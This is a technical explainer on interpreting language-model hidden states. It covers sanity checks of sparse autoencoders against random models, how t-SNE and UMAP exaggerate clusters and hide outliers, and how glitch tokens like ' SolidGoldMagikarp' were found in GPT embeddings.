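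In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its three random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also often reconstructed hidden states about as accurately for random models as for trained ones. A good average score therefore gives a developer little reason to conclude that the features came from anything the model had learned.

The control helps explain why. It keeps all the learned weights except the embeddings, but gives "papers" a different vector each time the word occurs. In the random versions, "papers" always starts from the same vector, and the random layers preserve much of that consistency. The score seems to depend mostly on this consistency rather than on training.

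Part of the argument is algebraic. If the embeddings are a sparse mixture of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying them by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but the same few numbers in z are active, so an autoencoder can still find them. Real layers aren't linear, and in Heap and colleagues' experiments with small networks, random non-linear layers sometimes made the data look sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes.

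### How the random features differ

The highlighted text contains clues that the average score doesn't reflect. One feature from the Step 0 model highlighted "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. A feature from the fully randomised model highlighted "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". These features respond to a spelling regardless of its meaning. But some features of trained models do this too, such as one that highlighted "Security", so a few examples wouldn't be enough to tell which kind of model they came from.

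Heap and colleagues measured this difference with token entropy. The formula is the same as for the entropy in TokenScope, except that p(v) is the share of a feature's total activation, over its top passages, that falls on token v. The entropy is 0 for a feature that responds only to "papers" and log 4, or about 1.39, for one that responds equally to "growth", "development", "progress" and "improvement".

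In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers combine different words into broader concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and didn't rise in the same way, so most of their features remained tied to one or a few tokens. The fuzzing score didn't reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is easy to describe, and a description such as "the word 'papers'" can score very well.

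Informative features have both high entropy and a high score, meaning they respond to many different tokens and a description still predicts which ones. High entropy alone isn't a sign of quality, since the control had consistently high entropy and useless descriptions. Heap and colleagues found informative features in the trained model, while in the random versions, scores tended to fall as entropy rose.

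They stress that their result concerns the average score, which is a poor indicator of whether a feature reflects learned computation. It doesn't show that autoencoders fail on trained models.

### Why small models showed a larger gap

The scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small. The random versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and earlier research on a one-layer model had found a clear difference.

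Heap and colleagues suspect that the size of the autoencoder matters. Their autoencoders had 64 features per hidden-state dimension, or 32,768 for Pythia-70M and 262,144 for Pythia-6.9B. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the larger autoencoder could give every token its own feature, which would be easy to describe. The smaller one would have to combine several tokens in some features, and in a random network those tokens would have little in common.

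This is plausible, but one of their other experiments counts against it. They trained much narrower autoencoders on Pythia-1B, with only two features per dimension, and these scored about the same as the wide ones for both trained and random models. They also reduced the number of features active at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of width. A better test would vary only the width, on trained and random versions of one small model.

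### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 2 2B. In two versions, they set either the feature directions or the part that decides when a feature is active to random values, froze it, and trained the rest. In a third, the directions could change during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points.

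| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict activations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| How well a single feature identifies a concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing test might, for instance, try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still having its inhabitants speak French.

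These figures are striking, but some of them come from a baseline that was only partly random. The reconstruction score of 0.79 comes from the version whose directions could move. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning across 73,728 directions. When the directions could not move at all, the reconstruction score fell to 0.58 and the editing score to between 0.57 and 0.62. When the rule for activating features was random, only about 30% of features had a description score above 0.7. So three of the four tests do detect when a part is fully random.

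In one comparison of how well a single feature identifies a concept, an autoencoder with completely fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A developer who searches a large autoencoder for a "sentiment feature" will therefore probably find one, whether or not the model uses it.

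Their experiment with artificial data shows more directly that an autoencoder can reconstruct much of the variance while missing most of the true directions. They generated vectors from 3,200 known directions, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth, the type that Heap and colleagues used, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself.

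### Checks that do separate trained from random

Retraining the autoencoder is a useful check. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, changing only their random starting values. Roughly half the features in any one autoencoder had a close match in at least 95% of the others, while about a tenth had a match in almost none. With a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, even though the descriptions of its features could still score highly.

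The descriptions of unstable features in the trained model were also more superficial, with 38.9% mentioning a substring, such as "Tor" at the start of a word, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Removing unstable features did less harm to GPT-2's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. But features that don't reappear may still reflect real structure. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the hidden states in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided the same structure in different ways.

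The instability of features from a random network is slightly surprising, since a feature for a single word ought to be easy to find again. Each run may have grouped the tokens differently, because these autoencoders had 16,384 features and GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If so, a much wider autoencoder might find stable features in a random network too, which would make the check less useful. Stability also can't show that the model uses a feature. Testing that takes an experiment, such as switching the feature off.

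Tests that require specific knowledge can clearly separate trained models from random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment with models trained on chess moves. Features from the trained model reconstructed the positions of the pieces with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a random model. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess differs from language because useful chess concepts needn't be rare or tied to particular tokens.

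Easy guesses could inflate even the chess score. In the first layer, where the model had little information about the board, the features still scored 0.52 because many pieces were on their starting squares. Leaving those squares out reduced the score to 0.01.

*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) provides a recent counterexample in language as well. It compares a trained autoencoder with a random encoder of the same width, 131,072 features, on tasks that involve matching biomedical terms. Both give more weight to rare features, so any advantage of the trained one has to come from what it learned. The trained autoencoder's mean reciprocal rank was 0.10 to 0.13 higher, and the random encoder did worse than the original vectors alone. Trained features can therefore contain useful information that random ones lack, but the comparison didn't test whether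 their highlighted tokens would lead a developer to the right explanation of an error.

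## What t-SNE plots show about clusters and outliers

Bolukbasi and colleagues were right to check their UMAP plot of BERT's vectors with a classifier, because t-SNE and UMAP can draw sharply separated clusters from data with hardly any separation. Both methods can also place a vector that is far from all the others among the other points. These results follow from what the methods are designed to preserve, so neither means that the program has a bug.

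### How t-SNE places the dots

Van der Maaten and Hinton introduced t-SNE in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). The method takes n vectors x₁ to xₙ, such as hidden states, and represents them as n dots on a plane at positions y₁ to yₙ. It converts distances into affinities, which express how strongly two points count as neighbours, and looks for positions that match the vectors' affinities rather than their distances.

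For each point i, t-SNE computes an affinity to every other point j:

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

The sum runs over all points except i, so the affinities of one point add up to 1, much like attention weights. The scale σᵢ determines how far the neighbourhood of point i reaches. The user chooses a perplexity, and the program searches for the σᵢ that satisfies

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σⱼ p(j|i) log₂ p(j|i)

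If a point's affinity were split equally among 30 other points, with none for the rest, its perplexity would be 30. Typical settings are between 5 and 50. This perplexity is unrelated to the perplexity of a language model. σᵢ is smaller for points in crowded regions than for points in sparse ones.

t-SNE then combines the two directions, so that each pair has a single affinity:

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

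On the plane it uses a different formula, which comes from Student's t-distribution (the "t" in the name):

qᵢⱼ = (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²)⁻¹ / Σₖ≠ₗ (1 + ‖yₖ − yₗ‖²)⁻¹

The dots start close together at random positions. The program moves them in small steps to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of affinities:

C = Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

Two dots attract each other if pᵢⱼ is larger than qᵢⱼ and repel if it is smaller. In the early steps, the program multiplies every pᵢⱼ by a constant, a technique called early exaggeration. This strengthens the attraction and pulls neighbours into tight groups that can still move past one another. Van der Maaten and Hinton multiplied by 4 for the first 50 of 1,000 steps, and 12 is now a standard value.

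t-SNE uses a t-distribution because a plane has too little room to preserve all the distances in high-dimensional data. In ten dimensions, for example, 11 points can all be equally far apart, which is impossible on a plane. The t-distribution lets points that are moderately far apart in the data sit much farther apart in the plot. Two dots have to be 9.9 units apart for their unscaled similarity to fall to 1% of its maximum under the t formula, but only 2.1 units apart under the Gaussian formula exp(−d²) that an earlier version of the method used. Wide white gaps in a t-SNE plot are therefore partly a product of the formula.

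The divergence that t-SNE minimises also penalises separating true neighbours much more than putting distant points side by side. A pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, meaning true neighbours that the plot has separated, adds 0.23 to C. A pair with the values reversed, meaning distant points that the plot has put side by side, contributes −0.02. The second mistake still increases C overall, because the q values must add up to 1 and a higher q for this pair leaves less for the others, but the increase is small.

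UMAP first builds a graph that links each vector to its nearest neighbours (15 by default), then arranges the graph on the plane, also using attraction and repulsion. It minimises a cross-entropy instead of the divergence above. The two methods are closely related. Coda, Arias-Castro and Mishne (2025), in *Cluster and then Embed*, cite research in which changing t-SNE's exaggeration produced a range of plots, including ones like UMAP's. Weak exaggeration gave more distinct clusters and kept more of the nearest neighbours, while strong exaggeration brought out the connections between clusters.

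### Where t-SNE does well

Mathematicians have proved that t-SNE can find certain kinds of clusters. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (Li and Mossel, 2026) summarises the two best-known results. Arora, Hu and Kothari showed that if the data consist of round, well-separated clusters, the plot shows them as separate by the end of early exaggeration. Linderman and Steinerberger showed that each cluster shrinks exponentially fast during this stage, but they argued only informally that the clusters don't overlap.

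Both proofs assume an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of points, rather than the usual fixed value of 12. They also cover t-SNE only up to the end of early exaggeration, and in Li and Mossel's examples the plot changed significantly after that.

Still, t-SNE has done well in practice. Li and Mossel generated ten clusters of 100 points, all equally far from one another. PCA struggles with such data because no two directions can separate all ten clusters, and t-SNE did far better. Van der Maaten and Hinton plotted 6,000 images of handwritten digits and then classified each dot by its nearest neighbour. The error rate was 5.13% on the flat map and 5.75% with the original 784 pixel values. The map may have had a slight advantage because they used 60,000 images to compute the affinities, but it clearly kept the information about which digit was which.

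In all these cases, somebody knew the data had clusters and asked whether the plot would show them. A developer looking at hidden states instead sees clusters in the plot and wants to know whether the data has them.

### The same plot from strong and weak clusters

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, worked on this opposite problem. They measured the strength of clusters with the silhouette score, which for a single point is

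s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The average over all points is near 1 for tight, distant clusters and near 0 when the clusters barely differ.

Four points are enough to show the difficulty. They form two pairs, with a distance of 1 between partners and 3 between points from different pairs. Now add 100 to every squared distance (with enough dimensions, points with these distances always exist):

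| | Original points | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, partners | 1 | 101 |
| Squared distance, different pairs | 9 | 109 |
| Distance, partners | 1 | 10.05 |
| Distance, different pairs | 3 | 10.44 |
| Silhouette score | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Affinity to partner (perplexity 2) | 0.773 | 0.773 |
| Affinity to each other point | 0.1135 | 0.1135 |

The affinities stay the same because

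exp(−(d² + 100)/2σ²) = exp(−100/2σ²) · exp(−d²/2σ²)

and the factor exp(−100/2σ²) appears in every term of the fraction, so it cancels. t-SNE has no other information about the data, so it can't tell the two datasets apart. In this tiny example one can even work out the best possible plot. The partners lie exactly on top of each other, and the two pairs are 2.4 units apart. The silhouette score of that plot is 1, whether the data scored 0.67 or 0.04.

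Bergam and colleagues proved that for any clustered dataset, there is an "impostor" whose silhouette score is any chosen fraction of the original's, however small, and t-SNE has exactly the same possible final plots for both at every perplexity. They built one for a real dataset of 2,638 cells with 50 measurements each, and it was very hard to tell from the plots which dataset was which. The impostor preserves the order of each point's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, but not how much nearer the near ones are.

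UMAP's clusters changed position on the impostor dataset but looked just as distinct. Many people apply PCA before t-SNE. The t-SNE plots then no longer match exactly, but Bergam and colleagues still obtained similar plots from data with very different silhouette scores.

### Is that a flaw?

A plot that ignores the added constant is not always misleading, because independent noise in the vectors adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. If each of D coordinates has noise with standard deviation s, each squared distance grows by about 2Ds². For a hidden state with 4,096 numbers, s = 0.11 is enough to add roughly 100. The four points could therefore be two real pairs buried in noise. The plot would recover those pairs, while the silhouette score of 0.04 would give no sign of them.

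Bergam and colleagues grant this point. They drew samples from two overlapping clouds in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the distances between points became nearly equal, but the t-SNE plot still showed the two groups. This is probably the best argument for using t-SNE on language models, whose vectors have many dimensions and plenty of variation irrelevant to any one question.

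So the plot can be a good way to discover that two groups of hidden states might exist, but it's useless for judging how different they are. A developer who needs to know whether a model strongly distinguishes two kinds of prompt has to measure that on the vectors themselves.

### Nearly equal distances and one extra point

Because of the same cancellation, adding a large constant to all the squared distances in a dataset and then rescaling them doesn't change the t-SNE plot, but it can make the distances almost equal. So every plot that t-SNE can produce is also a plot of some dataset whose points are almost equally far apart. Bergam and colleagues made several versions of a set of 200 equidistant points, with squared distances that differed by about 1%, and got very different plots. Differences too small to matter in practice can therefore determine the whole layout. This doesn't mean that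 random noise usually yields tidy clusters, because the researchers chose the changes to produce those plots.

Li and Mossel proved that for exactly equidistant points, the layout with the lowest C puts all the dots on the same spot. For random points on a high-dimensional sphere, with a fixed scale σ, they proved that it puts nearly all the dots in one tiny disc. The program may stop at another layout before it reaches the one with the lowest C, and Li and Mossel suggest that t-SNE's good plots may sometimes depend on this.

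Adding a single point can also make clusters disappear from a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed them as two clusters. When they added one point at the average of all the others, the t-SNE plot no longer showed the clusters, but the PCA plot hardly changed.

This happens because the centre of a high-dimensional cloud is the nearest neighbour of almost every point in it, even though it isn't especially similar to any of them. In a round cloud with a standard deviation of 1 in each of 2,000 dimensions, two points are typically about 63 units apart, but each is only about 45 from the centre. Unless the two clouds are very far apart, the midpoint between them is also closer to most points than their other neighbours are. t-SNE therefore gives the midpoint much of the affinity that would otherwise hold each cluster together,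 and more of it at low perplexity.

t-SNE plots of text embeddings are also vulnerable, though less so. Adding 220 such points to the embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles roughly halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. The articles covered five topics, and the language model RoBERTa had turned each one into a vector of 1,024 numbers. UMAP plots changed less when a single point was added, but could also change considerably when many were.

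Bergam and colleagues describe these additions as an attack, but a developer could easily make one by accident, for example by adding the average hidden state to the data as a landmark. Computing the plot without any averages is safer.

### Why outliers disappear

A corrupted input or a faulty layer might produce hidden states far from all the others, so a developer could reasonably hope to see them as isolated dots. t-SNE is a poor tool for this. An outlier's affinities must add up to 1 like everyone else's, so σᵢ grows until the point has the required number of neighbours, however distant they are. The resulting attraction pulls its dot towards theirs. (Attention sinks have a similar origin.)

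In an earlier formula, an outlier had tiny affinities to every other point, so its position had almost no effect on the cost C and its dot could end up anywhere. Van der Maaten and Hinton included the averaging step in t-SNE to guarantee that every point has a noticeable influence on C.

Bergam and colleagues measured outliers by the width of the gap around them, divided by the diameter of the rest of the data. They proved that in a finished t-SNE plot of a large dataset this ratio can't exceed about 3.3, even if it is a million in the original data. In practice it rarely exceeded 0.2, and some outliers landed among the other points. In a sample of 5,050 financial transactions, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while PCA kept most of them separate from the rest.

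They added 1,100 distant outliers to the BBC articles, about one for every two articles, and the five topics looked as good as before. Someone who saw only that plot could not tell that a third of the data were outliers. UMAP also hid outliers, often placing them deeper inside the clusters than t-SNE did.

### Reading a plot of hidden states

| What the plot shows | What a developer may conclude | Check on the original vectors |
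|---|---|---|
| Two dots side by side | The vectors may be neighbours | List each one's nearest neighbours |
| A region with one label | The vectors may contain the label | Train a classifier and test it on new examples |
| A wide gap | Nothing about the distance | Compare distances within and between groups |
| A large or small cluster | Nothing about its spread | Measure distances to the cluster's average |
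| No isolated dots | Nothing about outliers | List the vectors farthest from their nearest neighbour |
| No clusters | Little | Try other perplexities and a classifier |

Even the first row needs the check, because a flat map can place points close together that are far apart in the data. Li and Mossel proved that any flat map, including a PCA projection, does this to nearly every point when many points are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

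Cluster size is uninformative because σᵢ adapts. If one cluster is ten times as wide as another but has the same shape, its points get σᵢ values ten times as large, and their affinities to one another come out the same. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) plots vectors from COCONUT and CODI, two methods that let a language model reason in hidden states instead of words. In COCONUT's t-SNE plot, the vectors from the last step form a compact cluster, while those from the first step are scattered around the edge. The paper nevertheless takes this difference in size as evidence that the model explores broadly and then commits to a small region. That may well be true, and the paper finds the same compression in two other projections, but the t-SNE plot adds little support. Measuring the spread of the original vectors at each step would settle the question. The same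 t-SNE plot separated correct from incorrect reasoning only weakly.

### A separate cluster of bad translations

An early plot of a translation model shows how to follow up a suspicion properly. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a model trained to translate from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish. It could also translate directly from Portuguese to Spanish without having seen an example, but its BLEU score was only 21.6, compared with 31.5 for a model trained on that pair.

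The researchers took 153 sentences that existed in all three languages and recorded the attention-weighted source vector at each step of each translation. On a t-SNE plot, many vectors from the untrained direction formed a large separate region, while others lay near the vectors from the trained directions. The translations in the separate region tended to have lower BLEU scores. This suggested that, for some sentences, the model might not be using the representation it had learned from the trained pairs.

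A gap on the plot couldn't establish that, so they returned to the full 1,024 dimensions. They treated each translation as a path through its vectors and computed the average distance between the path of the untrained translation and that of a trained translation of the same sentence:

dissimilarity = (1/m) Σᵢ ‖γ₁(tᵢ) − γ₂(tᵢ)‖

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are the two paths, and the tᵢ are m evenly spaced positions along them, so translations of different lengths can be compared. The correlation between this distance and the BLEU score was −0.42. Translations tended to be worse when the distance was greater, so the separation was not merely a product of t-SNE.

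However, the correlation is moderate and accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the scores. It also doesn't establish a cause, since an awkward sentence could both produce unusual vectors and be hard to translate. The plot reflected a real pattern but exaggerated it, because a separate region looks like an all-or-nothing difference.

### Overlapping outliers in a Llama model

In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) used UMAP to plot what the attention and feed-forward parts of LLaMA-7B, a 2023 model from Meta, add to the hidden states. The two kinds of output occupied clearly separate regions. After a reviewer questioned whether UMAP was stable enough for this, they ran it repeatedly. The separation appeared every time, and PCA showed it too. But in some runs, a few points landed so far from the rest that the others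 shrank into a small patch.

They considered several explanations. Very long vectors couldn't be responsible, because UMAP was set to compare only directions. Vectors close to zero could have caused the problem, since their directions are practically random, but the shortest vector had a length of 0.87 and the median was 5.73, which ruled this out.

They then traced the outliers in one run back to their tokens. Only two of the first 15 texts, out of 64, contained any. One text had a single outlier among 90,068 vectors. It was the feed-forward output of block 20 at a full stop after the heading "Russian Pancakes". The other text had 137 outliers, all from the attention output of block 19 and nearly all at a vertical bar.

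On the plot, the full stop and the vertical bars practically coincided. A developer would naturally assume that they had the same cause. But the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, so their directions were almost unrelated, while the bars had a similarity of around 0.9 to one another. The overlap was false, and only the comparison of the vectors revealed it. (They had already reduced the vectors from 4,096 to 512 dimensions with PCA, so this was not quite the original space.)

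The investigation did not explain the outliers. Fitting UMAP to 500,000 vectors instead of 100,000 produced extreme outliers almost every time, and a full day of adjusting the settings did not remove them. Other vectors for the same tokens were not outliers. So UMAP can hide genuine outliers, as in the BBC data, and can also place a few points far from the rest in one run but not in the next.

### Plots of true and false answers

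Many recent plots colour hidden states by whether an answer is true. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) includes one for Llama-3.1-8B, in which true and false answers from the TruthfulQA benchmark form distinct clusters at layer 14.

This time the plot agreed with a test on the full vectors. A linear classifier at layer 13 had an AUROC of 0.914, which means it scored a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one 91.4% of the time. The test used answers left out of training. This matters because each vector has 4,096 numbers and there were only about 280 training answers, so a linear classifier could probably have separated the training data perfectly even if the labels were random.

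Neither the plot nor the classifier shows that this can detect the model's own errors. The model only read answers supplied by the benchmark, and the wrong answers may differ from the right ones in wording as well as truth.

A clean separation can also hide a whole type of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides false answers into those that draw on something the model has learned about the subject and those that don't. On its t-SNE plots, the false answers that didn't draw on learned knowledge were moderately separate from the true answers, but those that did overlapped with them. Detectors that use the hidden states were also significantly worse at finding the overlapping kind. The overlap correctly indicated that these errors were harder to detect, but the developer could see it only by colouring the two kinds of false answer differently.

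### Counting the right neighbours

Precision and recall measure how well a plot preserves neighbours. Precision is the share of a dot's neighbours on the plot that are also neighbours in the data, and recall is the share of its neighbours in the data that are also neighbours on the plot. False overlaps lower precision, and splitting a cluster lowers recall. t-SNE tends to favour recall because the divergence it minimises mainly penalises separating true neighbours.

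van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, adapted the two measures to find out why an expected cluster is missing. They examine the graph of affinities before the program draws anything, and compare it with known labels:

precision(i) = (weight of i's links to points with its own label) / (weight of all i's links)

A point's recall is high if links connect it to the other points with its label. The lenient version allows a chain of links through points with that label, while the strict version requires a direct link to each one. No layout can properly separate labels that are already mixed in the graph. If the labels are separate in the graph but mixed in the plot, the layout caused the mixing.

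They tried this with t-SNE on three well-separated clusters of 50 points:

| Perplexity | Precision | Lenient recall | The affinities or the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | Very low | Each cluster breaks into many small ones |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Links connect each whole cluster |
| 68 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Three clear clusters; strict recall is also 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 1.00 | Links appear between two of the clusters |
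| 149 | 0.37 | 1.00 | Most of the weight links different clusters |

At a perplexity of 2, a developer would see dozens of groups where there are three. The right perplexity also depends on the data. For 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain scan, the common default of 30 broke up the classes, and the best-scoring perplexity found was 606.

The measures also revealed an artefact in a UMAP plot of the same fibres, where one class appeared in two pieces with another class between them. The split class had very high recall, so the graph had connected the whole class and the split must have come from the layout. In a second run with identical settings, the class appeared in one piece.

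The method needs labels and gives no information about distances between clusters. Also, if someone chooses the perplexity that best brings out the expected groups, the plot isn't independent evidence that those groups exist.

Coda and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by clustering the original data first. Their method then projects each cluster separately and arranges the projections without distorting them, which keeps the distances between clusters as accurate as two dimensions allow. If the clusters overlap, the user can stretch the gaps by a known factor. The plot depends on the quality of the clustering, but the reader knows which step produced the groups. They also note that starting t-SNE or UMAP from a PCA layout instead of random positions may make the arrangement of clusters more meaningful.

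### Repeated runs and perturbed data

One precaution is to run the projection several times and trust whatever stays the same. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tested how well this works for UMAP on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs each. Stability varied widely. On a simple dataset of circles, the number of apparent clusters changed from one run to the next, even with the same settings.

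The paper recommends aligning the runs and plotting each point at its median position. On the circles, this revealed the real clusters. Across all the datasets, the median plots scored about as well as single runs on most quality measures.

But a pattern that stays the same across runs may still be noise. The paper also describes UMAP projections of points from a single round cloud in three dimensions, which has no clusters. The plots showed patches of higher and lower density, and the median of 1,000 runs was almost identical to any single run. A developer who repeated the plot, as most guides advise, would have become more confident in a meaningless pattern.

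Repeating a UMAP run can expose an unstable layout but not a chance pattern in the sample, because every run uses the same points and only the random choices in the layout change. In any sample, a few points happen to lie close together, and UMAP treats them as neighbours each time.

The paper also tested the data by adding a little random noise to the vectors before each run or leaving out some of the points. Noise of 1% to 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on quality. More noise or fewer points generally made the plots worse at showing close neighbours, though often better at showing the overall arrangement. The paper did not test t-SNE this way or study whether people interpret the median plots more accurately.

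With a language model, the developer can usually run the model on a new set of similar texts and plot those hidden states separately, which is a better check than adding noise. A cluster that appeared by chance in one sample is unlikely to appear in the next.

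## Untrained tokens found by examining the embedding space

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) found one of the best-known faults in language models through lists of nearest neighbours, without a t-SNE or UMAP plot. *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* describes how they came across it while developing a way to find prompts that make a GPT model write a chosen word. Their method relied on related tokens having similar embeddings, which they examined by clustering the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

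### The same strings in list after list

Rumbelow and Watkins grouped the token embeddings with k-means, which starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats both steps until the clusters barely change. Many of the clusters made sense. To see what a cluster had in common, they looked up the token nearest its centre, and kept finding the same few strings, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint". (The space at the start is part of the token.) These tokens had nothing to do with the cluster's members and rarely belonged to the cluster.

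The odd tokens lay close to the average of all the embeddings. In GPT-J, an open model with the same vocabulary, " SolidGoldMagikarp" was 0.063 from that average, while a typical token was 1.003 away. The researchers guessed this after their first guess, that the odd tokens had the shortest embeddings, turned out to be wrong.

A short calculation shows why such a token can be nearest to so many cluster centres. Suppose every token in a large cluster is 1 unit from the overall average, and the directions from that average to any two of them have a cosine similarity of about ρ. Then

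distance from the overall average to the cluster centre ≈ √ρ

distance from a typical member to the cluster centre ≈ √(1 − ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, these distances are 0.45 and 0.89, so a token at the overall average is nearer to the cluster's centre than the cluster's members are. The midpoint that spoiled Bergam and colleagues' t-SNE plot had the same property. In their follow-up, *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins found that the odd tokens appeared among the nearest neighbours of almost any token they looked up.

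### Tokens that models could not repeat

An odd neighbour list alone doesn't show that a model is faulty, but ChatGPT made errors when Rumbelow and Watkins asked it about the strings. It repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" and " TheNitromeFan" as "182". A version of GPT-3 responded to similar requests with evasions, insults and unrelated words.

They then asked that version of GPT-3 to repeat every token in the vocabulary, and gave the few thousand suspect tokens to ChatGPT in lists of 50. This left 374 tokens. They classed 241 as "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website". About 133 were "truly weird".

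A further test gave three smaller models three examples of a string and its exact copy, followed by a new string to copy:

| Model | 85 odd tokens | 100 English words | 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 21% | 82% | 89% |
| GPT-2 XL | 51% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-J | 20% | 100% | 100% |

The nonsense strings are the most useful control. The models had probably never seen them either, but could copy them using more familiar tokens. An unfamiliar string is therefore not enough to cause the failure, which suggests that the cause is the single token representing each string the models could not copy.

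### What a projection would have shown

In GPT-J, the embeddings of 27 tokens lie within 0.064 of the average embedding, so no two of them are more than 0.128 apart. t-SNE would probably have drawn these tokens as a small clump, and someone who read the labels in that clump could have found them. But the plot would have had over 50,000 dots and many other clumps, and it would not have shown that this one was exceptionally tight or lay in the middle of the data.

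On a PCA plot, the same tokens would land in the middle, where many ordinary tokens overlap. PCA might separate the odd tokens in GPT-2 XL, where they are unusually far from the average embedding. t-SNE would tend to pull them closer to the other tokens, as it does with other outliers. A histogram of distances from the average would have been more useful than either projection.

### How such tokens enter a vocabulary

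Developers build the vocabulary of a GPT model with byte-pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single bytes and merges the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full. The developers then train the model, often on different or more carefully filtered text.

Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that many of the odd strings came from Reddit threads, online shops and game logs that were not in the training text. The token " davidjl" fits this explanation, since Willison (2023), in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*, tentatively traces it to davidjl123, a Reddit user with 163,477 posts in a counting forum. In June 2023, GPT-4 read the string as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL".

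Merging also leaves behind fragments of longer tokens. The program creates " TheNitrome" as a step towards " TheNitromeFan" and keeps both. If "Fan" nearly always follows " TheNitrome" in the text, the shorter token almost never occurs by itself.

The model never learns to process the input embedding of a token that is absent from the training text. Rumbelow and Watkins offered this as a possible, partial explanation. They had no token counts from the training text and no good argument for why such tokens should gather near the centre.

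### Was the centre the right place to look?

The position of the odd tokens varied considerably between models, as the distances for " TheNitrome" show:

| Model | Distance of " TheNitrome" from the average | Mean distance of all tokens | Same table for input and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 1.54 | 3.39 | Yes |
| GPT-2 XL | 3.32 | 1.84 | Yes |
| GPT-J | 0.06 | 1.00 | No |

A reader of the first post objected that the clustering result was an artefact of GPT-2's design and would not carry over to GPT-3. GPT-2 uses one table of embeddings both to read tokens and to score possible next tokens. Even a token that never occurs therefore gets some training, because every step lowers the scores of tokens that did not come next. In the simplest form of training, one step changes the vector of such a token by

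−η · pᵢ · h

where η is the learning rate, pᵢ is the probability the model gave the token, and h is the final hidden state. Over many steps, all the absent tokens move in much the same direction. Their position could then reflect how the model avoids writing them, not how it reads them.

The table supports only part of this objection. GPT-J has separate input and output embeddings, yet its odd tokens are the closest to the mean embedding, so sharing can't be the whole explanation. But the two GPT-2 models each use the same embeddings for input and output, and the same token is closer to the mean embedding than average in one model and farther than average in the other. Closeness to the mean embedding is therefore not a general sign of an untrained token.

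Another reader tried to explain why a model might be unable to write a token near the centre. If a model always picks the highest-scoring token, it picks the one with the largest h·eᵢ, where eᵢ is the token's output vector. Suppose e₀ is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with positive weights aᵢ that sum to 1. Then

h·e₀ = Σᵢ aᵢ(h·eᵢ)

and an average can't exceed its largest term, so that token can never be the sole winner.

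The reader tested this on GPT-J's embeddings, using 3 million random directions in place of h. 
There were 510 tokens that never came first, including 85 of the 133 weird tokens, one of which was " SolidGoldMagikarp". When random vectors replaced the embeddings, every token came first at least 16 times.

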